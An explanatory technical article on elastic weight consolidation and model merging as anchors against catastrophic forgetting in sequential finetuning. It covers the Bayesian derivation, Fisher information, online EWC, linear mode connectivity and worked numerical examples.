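# Elastic weight consolidation and model merging as anchors to a base model in sequential finetuning

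## Sequential finetuning, forgetting and the idea of an anchor

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and model merging are two ways to limit what a neural network loses when its developers train it on something new. Both keep the network close to an earlier version of itself. EWC penalizes moving away from that version during training, while merging usually averages the new network with the old one afterwards.

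A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss measures, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeats a gradient step many times, each time moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

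Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous mixed body of text. Finetuning continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset, such as maths problems or legal questions. The "base model" is the model before the finetuning under discussion, whether it was only pretrained or had already learned to follow instructions. In sequential finetuning, developers train one model on several tasks in turn and no longer have, or no longer use, the data from earlier tasks.

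### Why task B overwrites task A

The loss on task B depends only on task B's examples, so a gradient step will move a weight that task A relied on whenever the move helps with B, even if it harms performance on A. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the harm would be slight because the effects of many small updates on old tasks would mostly cancel out, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), an overview of the field. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, then trained simple networks on one set of data after another and found drastic forgetting after only a little new training. McCloskey and Cohen called it catastrophic because they considered it so much worse than human forgetting, and the term is still used.

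Language models also forget earlier tasks when finetuned sequentially. In *Soup to Go*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) finetuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-weight model, on maths until it solved 38% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After they finetuned it on law, it solved none. Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion weights, fell from 60% to zero after the same sequence.

The geometry of A's loss explains why forgetting can be so severe and why it might be avoidable. When training on A has finished, the gradient of A's loss is close to zero, so very small changes to the weights do almost no harm. For somewhat larger changes, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, use a standard approximation in which the loss on A grows with the square of the change, multiplied by the curvature of the loss in that direction. Curvature varies greatly between directions,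 so a network can still do A well after a long move in a flat direction but fail at it after a short move in a sharply curved one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, the DeepMind paper that introduced EWC, argue that large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, so there is probably a good solution for B near the solution for A. However, plain gradient steps on B have no tendency to reach that nearby solution.

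Forgetting usually occurs even though the network has room for both tasks, since the same network learns both if developers interleave examples of A and B. Sometimes, though, pretraining has used up the network's capacity, and an anchor cannot create more. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a tiny model of 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), about 17,000 per weight, and then finetuned it on Spanish. Even with a penalty designed to protect its English, the model could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. A model pretrained on just 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English.

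A fall in a test score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) cites earlier work by Kotha and colleagues for the view that much measured forgetting may be lost access to knowledge that the weights still hold. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found a pattern consistent with this view. Most of the decline in their finetuned models was on tests that require the model to write something, such as code, a worked solution or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores held fairly steady. They leave the explanation open. From here on, "forgetting" means the fall in performance, whatever its cause.

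Much of the early research used small networks trained from scratch, and it is unclear how far its results apply to pretrained models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, reviews studies of language models in which pretraining reduced but did not eliminate forgetting during sequential finetuning.

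### Two ways to hold on to earlier weights

An anchor is a fixed set of earlier weights that training or merging pulls towards. EWC adds to the new task's loss a penalty that grows with the square of each weight's distance from the anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare this penalty to a spring that is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task, and they estimate that importance from gradients on the old task's data. The simpler L2 penalty treats every weight equally. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that if it is strong enough to protect the old task, it leaves too little freedom to learn the new one. In both methods, the penalty strength λ sets how heavily drift from the anchor counts against the new-task loss. Kleiman and colleagues point out that training also takes more memory, because the anchor's weights must be stored alongside the current ones at every step.

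Merging leaves the training alone. Developers finetune as they normally would and then combine the result with the anchor, weight by weight:

merged = (1 − α) × anchor + α × finetuned

Interpolation takes a weighted average of the anchor and the finetuned model. The mixing weight α is the finetuned model's share, so α = 0 gives the anchor and α = 1 gives the finetuned model. Averaging often fails for networks trained from different random starting points, because equivalent neurons can sit in different positions. Models finetuned from one base largely avoid this problem because pretraining has already fixed the arrangement of their neurons, as Crisostomi (2026) explains in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*. Crisostomi describes merging a finetuned model with its base to recover lost general skills as a common practice that researchers have studied less systematically than other uses of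 merging. One of the thesis's examples is a language model that had lost some of its ability to follow instructions after finetuning on animal sounds. Developers can also merge repeatedly during training, which makes the method similar to an L2 penalty.

### The original base or the latest checkpoint

After a single round of finetuning, the only natural anchor is the base model. From the second round on, the checkpoint from the previous task is a second natural anchor. The choice between them makes a large difference over a long sequence, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose developers train on three tasks and merge after every run with α = 0.5, and each run starts from the last merged model and adds its own change.

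If each merge uses the latest checkpoint as the anchor, the model keeps half of each task's change. The first task counts as much as the third, and the model can move further from the base with every task. If each merge uses the original base instead, it halves everything the model has learned since pretraining. After three tasks, the model retains half of the third task's change, a quarter of the second's and an eighth of the first's. The actual fractions will differ because real training runs interact. Anchoring to the base therefore protects what the model learned in pretraining but weakens what it has learned since. The latest checkpoint also protects the later tasks when used as the anchor, but it doesn't limit the model's total distance from the base.

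Kirkpatrick and colleagues handle a third task by keeping the weights near the solutions for both earlier tasks, using either two penalties or a single combined one. Kleiman and colleagues replace the anchor after each task with the newly merged model. Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, compared several methods on models that link images and text, over sequences of 20 to 100 tasks. One method started every task from the original base and averaged all the resulting models. This method was poor at accumulating new knowledge, and its best overall score over 20 tasks was 54.6%, against 59.1% for ordinary sequential finetuning with some old data mixed in. The best method kept a running average of all the models so far and used it both as the starting point for the next task and as the model to deploy. This average moves with each task but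 still includes the earlier models, which suggests that an anchor can be a compromise between the base and the latest model.

### Other remedies

The main alternatives to anchoring the weights include rehearsal and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Rehearsal mixes a share of old-task data, commonly 5% or 10%, into the training on the new task, and methods that store no data are usually compared with it. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which restricts how finetuning can change the model.

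Output-based penalties let the weights move freely and penalise changes in what the model predicts. Developers can measure these changes with the KL divergence, which captures how far one probability distribution lies from another, or they can use distillation, in which the new model learns to reproduce the old one's predictions. Van de Ven and colleagues think penalising outputs may be the more effective approach, since it is very hard to work out how much each weight matters to a network's behaviour. They call the inputs on which such a method compares the two models "anchor points", which is unrelated to the use of "anchor" for earlier weights. Suitable inputs can be hard to find once the old data has gone. For language models, Marek and colleagues let the old model generate them. When they finetuned a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, a KL penalty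 on self-generated text almost entirely removed the forgetting.

Some evidence suggests that forgetting is more closely tied to changes in a model's outputs than to changes in its weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the KL divergence between the finetuned model and its base, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets, whichever training method was used. The relationship seems real but loose, since *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 in its own experiments, with cases where a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting.

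### Reading the cost on two axes

A model that isn't trained any further won't forget anything, so an anchoring method has to be judged on how well the model learns new tasks as well as how well it retains old ones. A single average score doesn't separate the two. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of two networks that both average 50% across two tasks. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second because it forgot the first, while the other scores 100% and 0% because it never learned the second.

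The remedy is to plot performance on the old tasks against performance on the new one. On the new-task axis, an anchored model's shortfall is measured relative to the same model finetuned without an anchor. Anchoring methods have an adjustable parameter, λ for a penalty and α for a merge, and varying it traces a curve between the freely finetuned model and the anchor. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) draws such a curve by varying the strength of a penalty on LoRA's weights. One method is better than another only if it does better on one axis at an equal value on the other. A point with less forgetting and less learning may come from the same method with a different parameter value.

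Comparisons of LoRA with full finetuning show how much this can matter. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reported that LoRA learned less than full finetuning and forgot less, although its curves were mixed and seemed to favour LoRA for code and full finetuning for maths. Liu and colleagues later ran both methods at a range of learning rates. They could reproduce the earlier result by using only the learning rate at which each method learned most. Over the full range, however, for every LoRA checkpoint in their GPT-2 experiments there was a fully finetuned one that forgot less and learned at least as much, provided that finetuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) as pretraining. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full finetuning.

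The same caution applies to the unanchored run that serves as the baseline. Joshi and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task with different settings. Compared with the run that did best on the new task, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on that task but 9.27 points higher on a set of general tests. An experimenter who compared an anchored model only with the run that did best on the new task could credit the anchor with about nine points that a lower learning rate and smaller batches provide without it. Lower learning rates do need more steps to reach the same new-task loss.

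Joshi and colleagues also tracked how far the weights had moved, by several measures of distance, and saw no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't. This is a problem for the idea of an anchor. Kleiman and colleagues, however, found that smaller distances went with better retention when they varied only how often they merged Pythia back towards its maths checkpoint. It solved no maths problems at a distance of 91 and 36% of them at a distance of 11. Staying closer seems to help within one training recipe, but distance is a poor guide when comparing different recipes, presumably because the direction of the movement also matters. That is an argument for constraining some weights more than others, if anyone can estimate well enough how much to constrain each one.

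The usual upper reference on these plots is joint training, in which the model sees the data of all tasks at once. Sequential finetuning doesn't allow this, so joint training serves as a target rather than a competing method. It generally sits near the top right corner, good at both tasks, but a sequential method can beat it. When Kleiman and colleagues trained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, jointly on code and maths, it solved 9% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 40% of those in GSM8K. A model that they trained on code and then maths, and merged once at the end with its code checkpoint, solved 18% and 49%. A badly balanced mixture or poorly chosen training settings could explain the weak joint result, so a method that beats one joint training run might not beat a better-tuned one.

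## Theory of the penalty: deriving elastic weight consolidation

EWC penalizes changes to a weight strongly if task A's data left little doubt about its value, and weakly if many other values would have served task A about as well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive this rule from Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about the weights as a probability distribution. The derivation starts from an exact formula and makes three approximations, each of which loses some information about task A.

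### Task A's posterior as task B's prior

Let θ stand for the full list of weights. A prior is a probability distribution over θ before some data arrives, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other by multiplying the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the data. Learning can therefore proceed in stages, with the posterior from task A serving as the prior for task B. In logarithms, the products become sums:

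log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A)

The left side measures how plausible a set of weights is, given both datasets. The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B, summed over B's examples, because the usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct outputs. The last term doesn't depend on θ, so it doesn't affect which weights are most plausible. The middle term, log p(θ | A), contains all the information about A that is relevant to training on B.

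The formula so far is exact, provided that the two datasets are independent given the weights. Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* that a chain of exact updates like this ends at the same posterior as learning from all the data at once, whatever the order of the tasks, so forgetting would not arise. But p(θ | A) assigns a value to every possible combination of weights, which nobody can compute or store for a neural network, so EWC needs a compact substitute.

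### The Laplace approximation

The negative of the middle term, −log p(θ | A), is essentially the loss on task A, viewed as a function of the weights. Training on A ended at its minimum, θ_A, which will be the anchor. Near that point, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss by a quadratic bowl:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A)

H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. Each diagonal entry is the curvature along one weight, and the other entries measure how pairs of weights interact. The expansion has no linear term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. A distribution whose negative logarithm is a quadratic bowl is a Gaussian. This step, called Laplace's approximation, therefore replaces the unknown posterior with a Gaussian that peaks at θ_A.

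The quadratic approximation keeps only the shape of task A's loss right around θ_A. It ignores more distant solutions that are also good for A, and it treats a curved valley of good solutions as straight. The assumption that the gradient is zero at θ_A is also an idealization. If developers stopped training on A early, some moves away from θ_A would still improve A, and EWC penalizes those moves like any others.

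Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, notes that under some conditions the approximation becomes exact with unlimited data, but that it tends to be overconfident with finite data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found one sign of overconfidence in a network that had learned an Atari game, where random changes that should not have affected its output still lowered its score. They call the reliance on a single point "a significant weakness" of the method.

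### The Fisher information in place of the Hessian

Second derivatives are expensive to compute in a large network. Away from an exact minimum some of them can also be negative, and a negative value in the penalty would reward drift. EWC therefore replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives and can't produce a negative penalty. For weight i, the diagonal Fisher information is

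F_i = E over x from task A [ E over y from p(y | x, θ_A) [ (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)² ] ], with the derivative taken at θ = θ_A

E stands for an average, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) separates the two averages in this definition. The outer average is over the old task's inputs. The inner average is over the possible outputs for each input, weighted by the probabilities the trained network gives them, so the definition doesn't use the dataset's labels.

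For example, suppose a yes-or-no classifier has a single weight w, the log-odds of yes are w times the input, and the probability of yes is 0.8 when the input is 1. For that input, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to w is 0.2 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no". The inner average of the squares is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Without the squares, the average would be zero. The second derivative of the loss is also 0.16, so the Fisher information equals the Hessian exactly here.

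In a deep network the Hessian has a further part, which depends on the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the real answers. Those gaps average out if the network's probabilities match how often each answer really occurs, and the Fisher information leaves this part out altogether. Huszár states the condition as near-perfect predictions on task A and writes the substitution as

H ≈ N_A × F + H_prior

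where N_A is the number of examples in task A and H_prior is the curvature of whatever prior the weights had before task A. EWC drops H_prior.

The Fisher information can also be understood without Bayes' rule, as a measure of how much the network's predictions change when the weights change slightly. For a small change, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about half the squared change times the Fisher information. EWC therefore locally approximates a penalty on changes in the network's outputs, measured on the old task's inputs. Developers need those inputs only once, to compute F before they lose access to the data. Many simplify the calculation, usually the inner average, which affects both the quality of the estimate and the best value of λ.

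### Keeping only the diagonal

The full Fisher matrix of a network with a billion weights has a billion billion entries. EWC keeps the billion entries on the diagonal and sets the rest to zero. According to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, earlier quadratic penalties worked only for small models because they had to invert matrices with a row for every weight or repeatedly recompute the curvature. EWC's running time grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples. For each weight, it stores the current value, the anchor and the importance.

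The diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights. Suppose that task A depends only on the sum of two weights, with a loss of half the squared change in that sum. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum and the loss unchanged. Raising both by 1 changes the sum by 2 and increases the loss by 2. The diagonal penalty, before scaling by λ, is 1 in both cases. This is too large for the harmless change and too small for the harmful one, and no choice of λ fixes both errors.

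In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) keep the interactions between weights within each layer, compressed enough to be practical, but ignore those between layers. They report substantial gains over diagonal methods on long sequences of tasks. The interactions within layers evidently matter, at least in the small networks of that period.

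### The loss and its one setting

Putting the pieces together gives the loss that EWC minimizes while training on task B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

At every training step, the penalty pulls weight i back towards the anchor with a force equal to λ × F_i × the weight's distance from the anchor.

The derivation leaves nothing to tune. It sets the multiplier in front of F_i to N_A, or to N_A divided by the number of examples in B if the training code averages B's loss instead of summing it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace this multiplier with an adjustable λ, which, as Huszár explains, gives better control over an approximation whose quality depends on the amount of data. An adjustable λ is also useful when the anchor is a large pretrained model. If pretraining used ten trillion tokens and finetuning uses ten million, the derived value of λ is a million, which weights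 the new task only in proportion to its share of all the data. Most people who finetune a model want the new task to count for far more.

### A worked example with two weights

In an example network with two weights, the anchor is at (0, 0) and the new task's optimum is at (1, 1). The new task's loss has a curvature of 1 in each direction, so it equals half the squared distance from (1, 1). The old task's loss is exactly quadratic around the anchor, and its curvatures are the Fisher values, 9 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Each loss is zero at its minimum.

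Each weight settles where the gradients of the new task's loss and the penalty cancel, which in this example is at 1 / (1 + λF_i). For λ = 1, the first weight settles at 1/10 and the second at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The table compares this result with other settings, including a uniform L2 penalty with a strength of 4.55, the average of the two Fisher values, 9 and 0.1.

| Method | Final weights | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
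|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | (1, 1) | 4.55 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | (0.53, 0.99) | 1.30 | 0.11 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.10, 0.91) | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (0.01, 0.50) | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Uniform penalty, 4.55 | (0.18, 0.18) | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Uniform penalty, 1.77 | (0.36, 0.36) | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| EWC, λ = 1, Fisher values swapped | (0.91, 0.10) | 3.72 | 0.41 |
| No training on the new task | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 |

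EWC with λ = 1 gives a lower loss on both tasks than the uniform penalty of 4.55. A fairer comparison weakens the uniform penalty until its new-task loss matches EWC's, at 0.41. The old-task loss under the uniform penalty is then 0.59, nearly seven times EWC's.

Almost all of EWC's loss on the new task comes from the first weight, which contributes 0.405 of the 0.409. The penalty barely restrains the second weight, so it can move close to where the new task needs it. An anchor adds substantial new-task loss when the old task is sensitive to a weight that the new task needs to move. Changing λ shifts loss between the two tasks but doesn't remove this conflict.

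The example favors EWC because the old task's loss is quadratic, the weights don't interact and the Fisher values are correct. Under those conditions, EWC with λ = 1 finds exactly the same weights as joint training on both tasks. The row with swapped Fisher values shows that importance weighting is worth using only if the importance estimates are roughly right. The new task does as well as before, but the old-task loss rises to 3.72, over six times what the uniform penalty gives at the same new-task loss.

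### When both tasks need the same weights

Even with perfect importances, EWC doesn't always beat a uniform penalty. Suppose the new task's loss depends only on the first weight. The second weight then stays at zero under any penalty. EWC with λ = 1 moves the first weight to 0.10, and so does a uniform penalty of strength 9. Whatever λ is, a uniform penalty nine times as large gives the same result, so the two methods have the same trade-off curve between the old task and the new one.

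EWC's advantage over the L2 penalty comes from allowing larger changes to weights that the old task hardly needs. If the weights that must change for the new task are all about equally important to the old one, EWC reduces to the L2 penalty. Its gain on real tasks therefore depends on how far those tasks rely on different weights.

When two tasks favor different values for the same weight, even joint training has to compromise. Henning and colleagues see this as a limit of every method that carries one posterior from task to task, since a single set of weights must then be acceptable for both old and future tasks. They instead keep a separate distribution over the weights for each task, which a second network generates when needed. The system must then infer which task an input belongs to, and they identify this as the main factor limiting their results. They also report that EWC itself improves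 dramatically when it has a small set of weights for each task and a way of inferring the task.

### Huszár's objection

With two tasks, EWC follows the Bayesian derivation except for its approximations and the adjustable λ. Huszár argues that it departs from the derivation from the third task onwards. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe adding a penalty after every task, so during task C separate penalties pull the weights towards θ_A and θ_B, their values after tasks A and B.

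The problem appears even with a single weight. Suppose task A's loss has its minimum at 0 and task B's at 1, both with a curvature of 1. After task A, the weight is at 0. Training on B with a penalty centered at 0 moves it to 0.5, which is also where joint training on A and B would end. For task C, the penalty should stand in for the combined loss of A and B, which has its minimum at 0.5.

Separate penalties put the centre in the wrong place. One pulls towards 0 and the other, equally strong, towards 0.5, so their combined centre is 0.25, which gives task A three times the weight of task B. This happens because 0.5 was already a compromise between A and B, not B's own optimum. A penalty around 0.5 therefore protects both tasks, and the additional penalty around 0 counts A's data a second time.

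The bias gets worse as the sequence grows. If ten tasks have the same curvature but different optima for one weight, separate penalties make its final value a weighted average of those optima, with 50% from task 1, about 17% from task 2 and only about 1% from task 9. Equal treatment would give each task 10%.

Huszár's correction reapplies Laplace's approximation after each task, to the whole posterior so far. This gives a single penalty centred on the most recent weights, with a strength equal to the sum of the earlier tasks' Fisher values, each multiplied by its own λ. In the example, the penalty has a centre of 0.5 and a strength of 2, which exactly matches the combined loss of A and B. Developers can discard the older anchors and keep a running total of the Fisher values, so storage stops growing with the number of tasks.

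Huszár also gives a version with separate penalties and corrected centres, for developers who want to return to an old dataset. This version calculates the correct centre for task B's penalty from the compromise. In the example this is (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0) / 1 = 1, which is task B's true optimum. If B's data becomes available again, developers can drop B's penalty and train on the data as though it were new.

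The EWC team replied in print that the penalty is empirically valid, which doesn't contradict the algebra. Huszár had already pointed out that a larger λ for later tasks partly offsets the bias, so experiments that tune λ automatically might never reveal it. His objection is correct as Bayesian reasoning, but it doesn't settle which version performs better in a real network, where the quadratic penalty is only an approximation.

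*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina et al., 2018) points out that the single penalty has no term pulling towards the older tasks' own solutions. It predicts that the single penalty will therefore remember those tasks less well, and demonstrates the effect in an appendix. Nothing is lost in the one-weight example, because each task's curvature is the same everywhere. In a real network, task A's loss might be shallow near 0 and steep beyond 0.4. A Fisher value measured at 0 misses the steep part, but the single penalty still uses that value when the weight is around 0.5. The paper says that the old Fisher values should strictly be recomputed at the new weights, but that this would take too much computation to be feasible. The single penalty therefore avoids the overprotection of the earliest tasks that separate penalties cause, but it relies on Fisher values that become more out of date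 with every task.

### Online EWC

Schwarz and colleagues adopted the single penalty and added a decay factor, γ, between 0 and 1. They call the result online EWC. It stores one anchor, the weights after the latest task, and one running Fisher value R for each weight. After task n, it updates the running value to

R_n = γ R_(n−1) + F_n

and while training on the next task it applies a penalty of ½ γ R_n times the squared distance from the anchor.

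With γ below 1, the influence of old tasks fades gradually. At γ = 0.9, a task's Fisher values shrink to about 35% of their original size after ten more tasks. Schwarz and colleagues used this decay partly to handle tasks that come back, since it removes some of the old contribution before the update adds a new one. The method only requires detecting that the task has changed, not identifying which task has returned, and a shift in simple statistics of the data is often enough to detect the change. They also wanted to free capacity, because a network of fixed size has to give up something old to keep learning.

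The one-weight example illustrates the capacity problem. With equal curvatures and γ = 1, the second task moves the weight halfway from the anchor to that task's optimum, the third task moves it a third of the way, and the tenth a tenth. *NORACL* (2026), a paper about networks that grow as they learn, derives a similar decline for EWC in a simplified model of a fixed-size network, where the share of new information that the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks. This slowdown isn't necessarily a fault of the penalty, since joint training on ten tasks that compete for one weight would also give each of them a tenth. With γ = 0.9, the share levels off at a tenth, however many tasks follow, and the oldest tasks lose influence over the weight.

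Schwarz and colleagues also found that the overall size of the Fisher values can differ greatly between tasks, so some tasks get much more protection than others. They therefore normalize each task's values before adding them to the running total. This departs from the Bayesian derivation, in which larger Fisher values mean that the data determined the weights more precisely, so those weights deserve more protection. Normalizing makes sense if the aim is to protect every task equally.

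Online EWC is now common. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* calls it one of two popular methods that keep the weights near settings suited to old tasks, and van de Ven uses the single-penalty version. The decay factor γ is often optional. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) describes the two extremes, where γ = 1 counts all past tasks equally and γ = 0 keeps only the last task's Fisher values. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses γ = 1 and rescales each task's Fisher values so that their average matches the first task's.

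The same 2026 paper leaves γ out of the penalty and keeps it only in the update, on the grounds that applying it in both places would shrink the earlier contributions twice. The formula from Schwarz and colleagues has γ in both places. The practical difference is small because the extra γ scales the whole penalty by a constant, which can be offset with a slightly larger λ.

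## Theory of merging: how averaging weights relates to a penalty

Penalizing drift during training is closely related to merging afterwards. A gradient step with an L2 penalty is the same as a plain step followed by a slight merge with the anchor, and if both tasks' losses are quadratic, a suitably weighted merge at the end gives the same weights as EWC. But merging after training, unlike the penalty, requires networks with weights between those of the anchor and the finetuned model to perform well.

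### Why the average of two networks can work

Varying the mixing weight α from 0 to 1 traces a straight line from one network to another. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines the error barrier as the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two ends. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. In practice, the paper counts a barrier below 2% as close to zero.

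Two copies of each image classifier were trained on the same data in different random orders. When the copies shared only their random initialization, the error along the straight line between their weights rose to the level of guessing for every network except the smallest. When they also shared the early part of training, this rise disappeared. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, and the first 20% was enough for the larger ResNet-50. Early training apparently determines which low-loss region a network ends up in, and later randomness only affects where in that region it stops.

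Pretraining has a similar effect on finetuning. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that there is generally no barrier between two models finetuned separately from the same pretrained weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that finetuning usually makes only small changes, so the model stays in the same low-loss region as its base.

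Merging with an anchor involves two losses, one for each task. The finetuned model can forget the old task even when there is no barrier, because the old task's loss can rise steadily from the anchor to the finetuned model without forming a peak. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, saw this loss rise along the lines from a network trained on one task to the same network after training on later tasks.

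Merging helps if most of that rise comes late on the line, after the new task's loss has fallen a long way. Quadratic losses have this shape because the old task's loss grows with α² while the new task's loss shrinks with (1 − α)². At the halfway point, the merged model has a quarter of the finetuned model's loss on the old task and a quarter of the anchor's loss on the new one. In the earlier two-weight example, merging halfway reduces the old-task loss from 4.55 to 1.14 but raises the new-task loss to 0.25.

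Better weights may lie off the straight line between two models. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on one task and then continued from there in two separate runs, one on a second task alone and one on both tasks together. A straight line with low loss on task 1 connected the jointly trained network to the original network, and a straight line with low loss on task 2 connected it to the network trained on task 2 alone. Together, these lines form a bent path from one task's solution to the other's through the joint solution, which a straight-line merge misses. The researchers found such solutions for sequences of up to 20 complex tasks, but only when the runs shared a starting point and the tasks had some structure in common.

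### When the line leaves the low-loss region

A shared base doesn't guarantee connectivity. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found large loss barriers between some text classifiers finetuned on the same task. The models formed clusters, with low loss on the line between any two models in the same cluster and barriers between clusters. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster largely ignored word order when tested on different data, while those in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. Models can therefore score well on the same task but solve it in incompatible ways.

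Extensive finetuning can also break the connection. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) interpolated between released base models and their finetuned versions and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. Four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights showed no barrier. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose by about 2.7 nats, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 15. For the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. These two models also started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 base, but their developers continued pretraining them on large amounts of specialized text.

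These figures may overstate how badly merging all the weights would do. Wang reports that the loss rises towards the base end of the line, yet the real base models handle Wikipedia text well. Wang describes interpolating the transformer blocks, the repeated layers that make up most of a language model. If the word embeddings and output layer kept their finetuned values, some of the increase came from their mismatch with the interpolated blocks. Even so, the contrast with the four connected models is large.

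Even a modest barrier doesn't ensure a good merge. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, finetuned small Qwen 3.5 models with LoRA on five separate domains, for between a quarter and five times the number of steps that gave the best validation loss. The barrier between pairs of models grew with training but stayed below 0.35. A plain average of all five lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy at the longest training time. Kozodoi et al. attribute this drop to interference between the models' changes. Merging one model with its anchor involves only one set of changes, so the drop could be smaller.

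### A penalty step as a small merge

Let η be the learning rate and g the gradient of the new task's loss. One gradient step with an L2 penalty towards the anchor θ_A is

θ_next = θ − ηg − ηλ(θ − θ_A) = (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ_A − ηg

Kleiman and colleagues show that the same result comes from a slightly larger plain step followed by a merge:

θ* = θ − [η / (1 − ηλ)] g

θ_next = (1 − ηλ)θ* + ηλθ_A

The mixing weight of this merge is α = 1 − ηλ. For example, with a learning rate η = 0.001 and λ = 10, each step is about 1% larger than a plain one, and the merge then moves the weights 1% of the way back to the anchor.

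For EWC, λF_i replaces λ, so each parameter gets its own mixing weight, 1 − ηλF_i. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues had already derived this form for EWC and several related penalties in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021).

They also follow the calculation over many steps. Each step multiplies the contribution of every earlier gradient by 1 − ηλF_i, so that contribution fades. It halves in about seven steps if ηλF_i is 0.1, and in about 7,000 steps if ηλF_i is 0.0001. The new task's gradients can therefore add up over a long period on weights that the old task hardly needs, but not on important ones.

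The exact equivalence holds only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also rescales the penalty's gradient, but it does not rescale a separate merge step. A λ that works well with one optimizer may therefore anchor the weights much more strongly or weakly with another.

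### The step-size limit

The merge form also shows when EWC becomes unstable. Without any gradient from the new task, each step multiplies a weight's distance from the anchor by 1 − ηλF_i. If ηλF_i is between 0 and 1, the weight moves part of the way back. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots the anchor, but by less each time. At 1.5, for example, a distance of 1 becomes −0.5 and then 0.25. Above 2 the swings grow, and at 2.5 a distance of 1 becomes −1.5 and then 2.25. Stability therefore requires

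η × λ × F_i < 2

for every weight. The new task's own curvature uses up part of this margin. If that curvature is c, the condition becomes η(λF_i + c) < 2. In the two-weight example, the learning rate can be almost 2 without a penalty but must be below 0.022 with EWC at λ = 10, because the first weight has a Fisher value of 9. Developers normally use the same learning rate for all weights, so the second weight must also take these small steps, although its own Fisher value is only 0.1.

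A few extreme Fisher values can destabilize training. Lubana and colleagues trained an image network with 1.2 million weights and found that EWC became unstable when only five weights had ηλF_i above 1. They treat 1 as the practical limit because the merge overshoots above it. The algebra allows values up to 2, but some of the five may have exceeded 2, and the new task's curvature could have lowered the limit.

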